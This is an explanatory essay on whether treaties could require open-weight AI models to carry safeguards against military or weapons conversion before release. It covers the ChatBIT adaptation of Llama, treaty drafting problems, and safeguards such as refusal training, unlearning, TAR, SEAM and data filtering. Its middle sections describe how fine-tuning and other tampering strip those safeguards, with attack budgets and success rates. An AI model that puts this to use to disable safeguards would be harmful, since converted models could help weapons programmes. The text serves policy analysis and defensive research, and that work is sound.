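# Treaty obligations to safeguard AI models against conversion before their weights are released

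## Released models, conversion and what a treaty would have to cover

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), which calls for joint rules on such models, gives as examples DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5 from China and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 from the United States. An army or weapons programme can download the same files as a student or start-up and train the model for its own purposes.

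*Conversion* here means modifying a released civilian model so that it serves a military, weapons or other purpose that a treaty prohibits. A *conversion safeguard* is a measure the developer builds into the model before release to prevent conversion or make it harder. A treaty could oblige states to ensure that their developers install such safeguards, though none in force appears to do so. Such an obligation is problematic because publication is permanent and the known safeguards are weak, so much depends on exactly what the treaty would require and of whom.

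### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program combines the weights with the user's text to calculate which word probably comes next. During training, the program guesses the next word of a passage, and a training procedure measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of words, the weights hold what the model has learned of grammar, chemistry and programming. This knowledge is spread across many weights, so nobody can open the file and delete the part about explosives.

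Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen body of text. A hospital might use clinical notes, an army military dialogues. It costs little compared with the original training, because the general knowledge is already in the file. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), makes it cheaper still. Suppose that one of the tables of numbers inside the model is a matrix W with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, about 26 million numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is, learns two thin matrices, B (5,120 by 8) and A (8 by 5,120), and puts

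W′ = W + BA

in its place. B and A together hold 81,920 numbers, about 0.3% of what W holds. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, describes LoRA as a crucial technique for Chinese researchers who adapt Llama, the open-weight model family of the American company Meta, to military and security work.

Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards. Weakening them by changing the model's weights or internal states is called *tampering*. Someone who wants to convert a model may have to tamper with it first, or may find that no safeguard prevents the conversion.

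### What goes out with the download

A developer that offers a model through a website or a programming interface runs the model on its own machines, so it can filter dangerous requests and answers, keep logs and close accounts. None of these safeguards is part of the weights. *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame on a release policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, also says that a company's online filters do not necessarily accompany a copy that runs somewhere else. DeepSeek therefore plans to test models it is considering releasing for download with the protections of its online service switched off.

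Someone who downloads a model gets only the safeguards trained into its weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests or an ignorance of certain subjects, and has full control over those weights. *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, called such guardrails trivial to remove from open-weight models.

The developer also cannot correct a mistake after release. An online service can be updated overnight for every user, but a model with 13 billion weights at two bytes each is a 26-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap memory stick and works without any contact with the developer. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely. A treaty duty therefore has to apply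 before publication, because afterwards a state can order the developer to do hardly anything that would affect the copies.

### The ChatBIT case

The clearest documented military case concerns Llama. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters on a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to answer questions on military subjects and called it ChatBIT. (It is unclear which Llama they started from, because Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta published the first Llama.) The researchers built ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to inform operational decisions. They wrote that they would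 later explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making.

It is hard to tell how good ChatBIT was. Cheung reports that it beat Vicuna-13B, another group's adaptation of Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, but these scores measure only how closely a text matches a reference text, which is thin evidence of usefulness in the field. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not specify whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, pointed out that ChatBIT's training drew on only 100,000 military dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (word fragments) behind most models. She seems right to doubt that the researchers created new abilities. But her point is less reassuring about conversion in general, because whoever fine-tunes a released model starts with what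 it learned in its original training. Meta had already done that large-scale training, so the military researchers needed to add only a small amount of data.

Meta relied on a licence to keep the PLA from using Llama. Its terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the company told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised. Pomfret and Pang note that a company has limited means of enforcing such terms on a public model. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers", and a commentary by RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, describes enforcement as a challenge. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers had to make up for Llama's limited military knowledge and uneven Chinese, but neither Cheung nor Reuters mentions a safeguard in the weights that they had to overcome. ChatBIT is therefore evidence about licence prohibitions, and it doesn't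 show how well a technical safeguard would have worked against the same six researchers.

### From the treaty to the developer

Treaties bind states, so a treaty would not directly bind companies such as Meta and DeepSeek. The usual solution is for each state to accept a duty towards the other states and then enforce it through domestic law. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for instance, requires each party to take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the development and production of the banned weapons on its territory, and the party's own criminal law then applies to laboratories and individuals. A treaty on released models would likewise need each state to enact a law that binds developers under its jurisdiction and gives some authority the power to check them.

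Existing domestic law may be poorly suited to released weights. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules on generative AI depend on whether a company provides a service to the public in mainland China. Read literally, such a rule might not cover a company that only posted weights for others to run. The treaty would have to define its own terms, the most important being "release", "covered model" and "prohibited conversion".

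*Release* means making a model's weights publicly downloadable, not offering the model through a website or programming interface. DeepSeek's policy already treats the two separately, so approval for the online service does not cover the download. The definition is less clear when users must fill in a form before they can download the weights. If a developer gives the weights to thousands of applicants and cannot control whether they share them, the effect is the same as a public release. A treaty that covered only unrestricted downloads would therefore encourage developers to add a form to avoid its obligations.

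The definition of *covered model* needs a threshold, or the duty would extend to toy models that students train as homework. A threshold based on capability, measured area by area, fits the purpose better than one based on size or training cost, since a model can be mediocre overall and still be dangerous at one task. Size and training cost are easy to measure, but a threshold near the frontier would have missed the Llama version behind ChatBIT, which Meyer (2024) describes in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* as far from cutting-edge. The capability measurement should also include what the model can do after cheap fine-tuning, because a converter would use the fine-tuned version.

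There is a good argument for exempting models no more capable than those already public. Such a model adds little danger, however capable it is in absolute terms, so a duty to safeguard it would burden the developer for almost no benefit. But if the treaty included this exemption, one careless release would also exempt every later model that was no more capable than the one released.

*Prohibited conversion* is the hardest of the three to draft. If the treaty banned all military use of released models, every party whose army used one to summarise documents would be in breach, and few states would sign. Meyer reports that Oracle was adapting Llama to synthesise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. If the aircraft are fighters, it is unclear whether that counts as a military purpose. Policing raises a similar doubt. Pomfret and Pang mention another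 Chinese paper on Llama for "intelligence policing", which is a state security use but hard to call a weapon.

A short list of purposes, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, would be easier for states to accept and probably easier to build safeguards for. A safeguard in the weights can respond only to subject matter, not to the user's intentions, and military question-answering covers much of the same subject matter as history and journalism. But a narrow list would leave ChatBIT outside the treaty. A definition of conversion that required modification would also exclude an army that typed its questions into an unmodified copy.

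### Four hard cases

If intruders copy a model that its developer never meant to publish and post it online, the developer has not released it. Other states would then have no complaint against the developer's home state under a duty that covers only release by the developer. Yet the stolen copy may be more dangerous than an ordinary release, because thieves can take a version from before the safeguards were added. The treaty would need a companion duty to guard unreleased weights, if only to stop a state from staging a theft to evade the duty on release. If the treaty's definition of release covers anyone who makes weights publicly downloadable, the state with jurisdiction over the person who posted the file would also have to act against that person.

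Base models create a different gap. Developers often publish both a base model, which has only learned to continue a text, and a chat version with extra training to follow instructions and decline some of them. A base model without safety training has no refusals to remove, so a treaty that only forbade removing safeguards would allow developers to publish the base model alone. The duty to safeguard therefore has to cover every set of weights released, including intermediate versions. The drawback is that many researchers and businesses want base models precisely for their adaptability, which is also what a converter is looking for.

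A treaty would also have to address copies modified by third parties, such as Vicuna, a harmless model that one group made from another's weights. Treating every modified copy as a new release, with the full duty attached, would burden hobbyists who have no means of testing their models. But if no modified copies counted, a developer could publish a well-protected model and leave an associate abroad to post an unprotected version. A middle course would treat a modified copy as a new release only if the modification weakens a safeguard or adds a listed capability. Someone would still have to detect such modifications, and the obvious place to look is the websites that host model files.

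Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, so no drafting can solve the problem of developers in states that stay out. A developer there may lawfully publish an unprotected model, and people in every party state can download it within the hour. Parties can forbid hosting and use on their own territory, but this will mainly affect law-abiding companies. How much the gap matters depends on which states stay out. The United States and China are both home to leading open-weight developers, so a treaty that included both would cover a good part of the field. If either stayed out, converters could readily use unprotected models released there instead.

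### Whom the obligation restrains

Even if every state joined the treaty and the safeguard worked, the treaty would not restrain everyone equally. Developers add many safeguards to a model that already exists, and they keep the earlier, unprotected version on their servers. If the safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, the developer can train a second version that includes it. The state where the developer is based can obtain the unprotected version by contract, or by order if its law allows. Its army can then adapt that version without having to remove any safeguards.

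The obligation therefore limits armies without comparable developers at home, armed groups, criminals and individuals, who all depend on downloading the model. It does not affect the releasing state's own military, so it works more like an export control than a disarmament measure.

Meta's licence is a partial parallel. A few days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Meta announced that it was making Llama available for American national security work, with Lockheed Martin and Palantir among its partners. According to Meyer, the contractor Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries’ vulnerabilities". He observes that this is roughly what the Chinese researchers had done, except that Scale AI had Meta's permission. Meta had waived, for the American military, a clause against military use that had not stopped a foreign army. A working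 safeguard in the weights would have prevented the foreign use, but it would not have stopped Meta from giving the American military access.

The duty would still have some value if it kept help with nerve agents away from armed groups, even if it restrained no major army. But leaving those armies unrestrained affects who would sign. The United States and China could each accept the duty with little military disadvantage, because each has domestic developers who can supply unprotected versions. States that rely on downloads would be agreeing to receive a restricted product while the suppliers kept the full one, and they might well ask for something in return. States without nuclear weapons accepted a comparable inequality in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in exchange for promises of civilian nuclear technology and disarmament talks. A treaty meant to restrain the releasing state's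 army too would need a separate rule on military use that covered all models, wherever they came from.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

The existing treaty closest in subject is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters relating to national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests. The convention places a general duty on parties to assess and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party could perhaps read that duty as a reason to regulate releases that criminals might exploit, but the convention does not require safeguards against conversion, and its defence exclusion means it does not cover conversion for military use at all.

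Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of this newer body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, its future seat. The report describes general aims of promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no duty on developers or on the release of weights. The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries along with Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The full member list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* includes neither the United States nor any member state of the European Union. Many of the founders would be downloaders under a treaty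 on released models, with China as the conspicuous exception.

At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China set up what the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI) and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to both sides' official texts, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was not even clear which incidents would justify using the channel. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, the former White House official Chris McGuire, thought the summit's limited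 results might be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

The November meeting in Shenzhen added a little. On 10 November, before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the remark from his prepared text. After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no written statement of this. On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would have "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on their content, their timing or how they would apply. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation"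 of the technology, which makes a binding treaty look distant for now.

Bessent's exchange on testing comes closest to addressing conversion safeguards, since any duty to safeguard a model before release requires an agreed way to test it. But he described an expectation, not an obligation, and by "release" he may well have meant the launch of an online service. The American testing programme is voluntary. It also excludes open-weight models, if the unnamed sources behind The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* correctly described the White House's position in August 2026. American officials would then bring to the exchange practices developed on closed models, whose developers can still add a filter or withdraw the model after launch.

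## What conversion safeguards do and how well they hold

A safeguard built into the weights can change how a model tends to behave or limit the knowledge it contains. The second kind leaves a converter much more work. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may still contain the relevant chemistry, so the converter only has to change its behavior. If that chemistry is missing, the converter has to train the model on it.

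Researchers judge a safeguard by its *tamper resistance*, or how well it holds up after a stated kind and amount of tampering. They often give the amount in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of text.

### Refusal training

To train a model to refuse, a developer pairs harmful requests with answers that decline them, and trains the model until declining is the more likely response. In a common variant, the developer supplies both a harmful and a safe answer to the same request and trains the model to assign the safe one a higher probability. Both methods change which answer the model gives, but leave the knowledge needed for the harmful answer in the weights.

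These safeguards work reasonably well against people who can only type questions, but very badly against people who can change the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) described them as breaking down after a handful of fine-tuning steps. OpenAI later confirmed the weakness on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%, while the model could keep its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

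### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. The developer assembles a *forget set* of hazardous text and a *retain set* of ordinary text, then trains the model to do badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set.

One such method, circuit breaking, changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. The developer adds small LoRA tables to several layers and trains them to preserve the activations on ordinary text but turn those on hazardous text at right angles to their original direction. This scrambles the information that later layers receive.

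*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared circuit breaking with the paper's own method, data filtering. Before any tampering, the two suppressed hazardous biological knowledge about equally well. But circuit breaking quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless text unrelated to biology. Evidently it had blocked the knowledge without erasing it. This fits a 2023 observation by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

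### Training against simulated tampering

If fine-tuning undoes a safeguard, a developer can try attacking the model during training and correcting it until the attack stops working. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method that Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this. The developer starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals or unlearning, and then repeats a loop:

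1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous material, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Measure how well the unattacked model still handles ordinary text.
4. Adjust the unattacked model's weights to improve both measurements.

In symbols, with θ for the model's weights, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

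Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a set of such attacks. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked model is still safe on the hazardous data D_TR. L_retain is low when the unattacked model still works on the ordinary data D_retain. L_retain is the sum of the model's next-word error and the squared distance between its internal states and those it had before the loop began. The developer chooses the two λ's to balance safety against usefulness. This balance is necessary because overwriting the weights with noise would give perfect tamper resistance but make the model useless.

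The safeguard's success depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again. For hazardous knowledge, entropy worked better. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next words. Training the attacked copy towards high entropy, which amounts to guessing, eventually held the simulated attacker back throughout the attack.

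Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 kinds of attack and reported that it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps, a large advance in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparison because it took a lot of computation, was delicate, and in earlier tests had struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency.

Part of the expense comes from simulating a fresh attack for every adjustment, which keeps the simulated attacks short. A June paper from Tsinghua University and other institutions, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER. The developer runs one long simulated attack and records the total change it makes to the weights, δ. For many steps afterwards, the developer trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change, by minimising

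α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the error on safe answers and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Because the developer reuses δ, the simulated attack can be much longer for the same cost.

The paper's main claim is that PATCHER cuts the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers) by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three benchmarks compared with the next-best method. These figures match the results for only one of the three sets of attack data in the main test. With that set, PATCHER lowered the success rate on the first benchmark from 56% under ordinary safety training to 18%. With another set, it lowered the rate only from 76% to 71%. Converters choose their own data, so the weaker result is at least as relevant to a treaty as the main claim.

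These tests come from the PATCHER paper itself and mainly used a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for long simulated attacks, but the argument assumes that the developer rehearses with the same data the attacker will use. Its error bound also grows with the length of the real attack, which a developer cannot know in advance.

### Self-destructing training

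A different approach lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but makes it ruin the model. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced one such method, SEAM, which relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

Let g_h be the gradient of the error on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the error on ordinary, benign ones. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give SEAM's self-destructive loss as the cosine similarity of the two:

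L_SD = cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If a converter takes one small step of size η to make the model better at harmful answers, the weights change from θ to θ − η g_h, and the error on ordinary tasks changes by about −η (g_h · g_b). If the developer has pushed the cosine below zero, this change is positive, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at harmful ones. SEAM combines this loss with an unlearning term and training on safe refusals, which helps keep the model useful.

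The calculation holds only close to the released weights, since both gradients change as the weights move. Before any attack, SEAM seems to make a model only slightly worse for ordinary users. A model with SEAM averaged 50.8% on four general benchmarks, against 51.6% for the same model without it, and could still learn harmless tasks about as well. However, Kuo and colleagues found that simple attacks get past both SEAM and TAR.

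### TamperBench

Developers of safeguards usually pick their own attacks and measures, so their claims are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking.

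The team used nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, training on harmful examples, and interfering with the model's internal states. For each model-attack pair, an automated search tried 40 settings. A grading program then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but were no longer very useful. One Qwen model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

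After tampering, the worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models and reached 0.86 to 0.90 for the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These scores don't measure how much harmfulness the tampering added, because some models were poorly protected to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before tampering. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores, so a hospital could weaken a model's refusals by accident.

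Of the five defended models, the one with TAR lowered the worst case most clearly, by 0.12. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the required answer format accounted for 8 percentage points of that loss, and wrong answers for the rest. In smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, tampering worked about as well as on the small models or better, so size alone seems to offer no protection.

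Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none robustly withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then retuned two of the defences and tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 under this weaker attack, but no configuration of either defence got harmfulness below 0.82 under the full-strength version. A developer could truthfully advertise the 0.07, so a pass mark would mean little without a stated attack budget, meaning the computing power, data, attempts and skill that a test grants the simulated attacker.

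The benchmark has two important limits. Its score measures how helpful an answer looks, not whether anyone could use the answer to build a weapon. Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, and left out models that had never learned the dangerous material.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter for biology. They used a language model to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which checked whether the content was hazardous. More than 90% of documents passed the keyword stage and needed no further check, so the filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped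 the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion tokens each. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The standard question set was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

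The filtered models also substantially resisted tampering through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. Harmless fine-tuning, which had defeated circuit breaking, did not bring the knowledge back.

But the filter left large gaps. A filtered model could still answer hazardous questions when given the relevant passage, which it might find itself if it could search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool might need little help from the model. In a later survey, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues counter that a model with knowledge of the subject may search better than one without it, as human experts search better than novices, though nobody seems to have tested this on large models. Circuit breaking stopped filtered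 models from using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false biology, which did not convincingly improve protection.

Filtering seems to work only against knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got poor results. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a harmful tendency, such as rudeness or readiness to comply, does not require precise facts and can emerge from almost any data. Detailed scientific knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove.

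Partly filtering the training data may not help. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half and reused an older filter for weapons-related content. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology. Developers that report filtering their training data can therefore have very different degrees of protection.

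### Several hundred steps or ten thousand

The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tamper-resistance defences withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps when someone other than the developer tests them. That looks hard to reconcile with the 10,000 steps reported for filtering.

The figures are for different methods. The several hundred steps apply to unlearning and other training that a developer adds to a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues discuss filtering separately and treat it as one of the field's successes. A plausible reason for the gap is that fine-tuning an unlearned model recovers knowledge still present in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

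The results also come from different testers. O'Brien and colleagues tested their own models, and their study has the same lead authors as the survey by Casper and colleagues, so the survey's favourable assessment of filtering is not independent. Casper and colleagues observe that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, far more than outside testers later find. It would be unsurprising if outside testers also found resistance to fewer than the reported 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so outsiders can check, as they could for any released model under a treaty.

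### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues assumed that a determined attacker could remove gpt-oss's refusals, and studied how dangerous the model could then become in biology and cybersecurity. Their simulated attacker had skilled staff, OpenAI's own training methods and a computing budget of up to seven figures in US dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the outside organisation SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of a leading DeepSeek model. In cybersecurity, it scored below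 o3 throughout, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this testing and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area. OpenAI then released the original model. The case for release therefore rested largely on the model's limited ability, and only a little on its safeguards. That argument gets weaker as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may eventually reach "High", and that a series of releases could get there even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

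The study probably understates the worst case for gpt-oss, because its training data were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. It is still more testing than other developers have reported. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025, and only gpt-oss came with tampering tests. The developers of six families mentioned some curation of training data, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance, although developers may do things they don't report.

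### Hazards and general military usefulness

None of these studies tested military conversion in the ordinary sense. Tamirisa and colleagues restricted knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, O'Brien and colleagues worked on biology, and Hossain and colleagues used general lists of harmful requests. In each case, someone could collect examples of what the model should not say or know.

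Filtering training data is much harder for targeting, surveillance or operational planning. An officer who uses a model to select targets might have it read hundreds of reports, extract places and times, rank the results and match them to available aircraft. An insurer needs much the same abilities to sort claims after a storm and send out assessors. A bank matches scattered records to one person to prevent fraud, much as a security service does for surveillance. These abilities come from the whole of the training data, so a developer can't remove them by filtering out 8% of the documents.

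The training methods have the same difficulty, which is clearest in SEAM's loss. SEAM works only if the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. If the military and civilian tasks are nearly the same, their gradients point in nearly the same direction (a cosine close to 1). With TAR, the developer would train the attacked copy to fail at planning and the unattacked model to succeed at it. The developer might technically meet both goals, but only by making the model very hard to fine-tune for civilian planning as well.

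Cybersecurity is an intermediate case. In Wallace and colleagues' hacking tests, the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking skill. A developer who fixes these faults for ordinary programmers will probably also make the model better at hacking. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

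A developer could still filter specifically military knowledge, such as doctrine, tactics and weapon specifications, out of the training data, but this would hardly hinder an army. There is reason to hope that filtering will hold for biological weapons, largely because good data on them are scarce. Armies, however, can fine-tune a model on their own manuals, exercise reports and intelligence files, much as the ChatBIT researchers used military dialogues. Even without fine-tuning, a filtered model can use a manual included in the prompt.

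Refusal training could cover military requests, but it is the easiest safeguard to remove by tampering. The evidence therefore gives some support to a treaty that prohibits a short list of purposes, with biological weapons the strongest candidate. No known safeguard is designed to prevent the kind of conversion that produced ChatBIT, which a broader treaty would also cover.

### What a state could spend

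Even in biology, most tests give the attacker very little compute. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs about 500 training steps. The 10,000-step attacks of O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly a hundred dollars at a rental price of a few dollars per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

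They are more hopeful that the cost of data will hinder conversion. The biological, chemical and cyber datasets and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That is a serious obstacle for an individual or a small group, but a state can hire biologists to assemble the material. OpenAI's study removed gpt-oss's refusals with a seven-figure computing budget, which is less than the price of one modern fighter aircraft.

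Both Tamirisa and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues exclude attackers who could train a comparable model themselves. This is sensible, since a state that can do so has no need to break a safeguard. That still leaves a large group of states that cannot build a leading model but could spend millions of dollars, and make thousands of attempts, on altering one.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A well-filtered model may already meet that standard for people without money or expertise. But if one well-funded group published an altered copy of the model, anyone could download it without repeating the work. Thousands of text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled are already in circulation.

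## Obligations of result: promising that a released model cannot be converted

A treaty could require each state to guarantee that nobody can convert the models released from its territory, and let the state choose the method, even though developers can so far only make conversion harder. Lawyers call this an *obligation of result*. The state breaches it if the stated outcome isn't achieved, however hard the state tried. An *obligation of conduct* requires a stated action or effort, so a state can meet it even if the desired outcome isn't achieved. If a treaty obliged China to take reasonable care over DeepSeek's releases, China could comply and still see a DeepSeek model end up in a weapons programme. If the treaty obliged China to allow only unconvertible models to be released, the same event would show that China had breached it.

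### From French contract law to the climate cases

The French jurist René Demogue proposed the distinction between obligations of result and obligations of means at the beginning of the twentieth century. According to *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, a party under an *obligation de résultat* guarantees a specific result, while a party under an *obligation de moyens* must only take care in performing the contract. The usual examples are a carrier, who must deliver the parcel, and a doctor, who must treat the patient competently but does not promise a cure.

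The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, took up the distinction in the 1970s for its rules on when a state is responsible for a breach. The *Sixth report on State responsibility* (1977), by the Commission's special rapporteur, Roberto Ago, proposed a separate article for each type of obligation.

Ago gave the terms a different meaning. In the commentary of the International Law Commission (1977), a state under an obligation of conduct has to use means that the treaty itself specifies, while a state under an obligation of result can choose its own. One example is the rule that a foreign submarine passing through territorial waters must travel on the surface and show its flag. A submarine that passed underwater would be in breach even if it did no harm. An obligation of conduct, the more lenient type for Demogue, could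 therefore be the stricter type for Ago. A requirement to filter all training data would be an obligation of conduct in Ago's sense, and a requirement to take reasonable care would be one in Demogue's.

States had trouble with the scheme from the start. According to a United Nations meeting record, Spain's delegate complained in 1977 that it was very difficult in practice to tell which type an obligation was. In 1999 a later special rapporteur, James Crawford, proposed deleting the articles. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2571st meeting* (1999) shows that they had little support left. Bruno Simma remarked that Ago's reversal had gone unnoticed for years. He thought the distinction helped lawyers interpret treaties, but called its value "cognitive rather than normative". Constantin Economides warned that many states wrongly believed they could never incur responsibility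 under an obligation of conduct.

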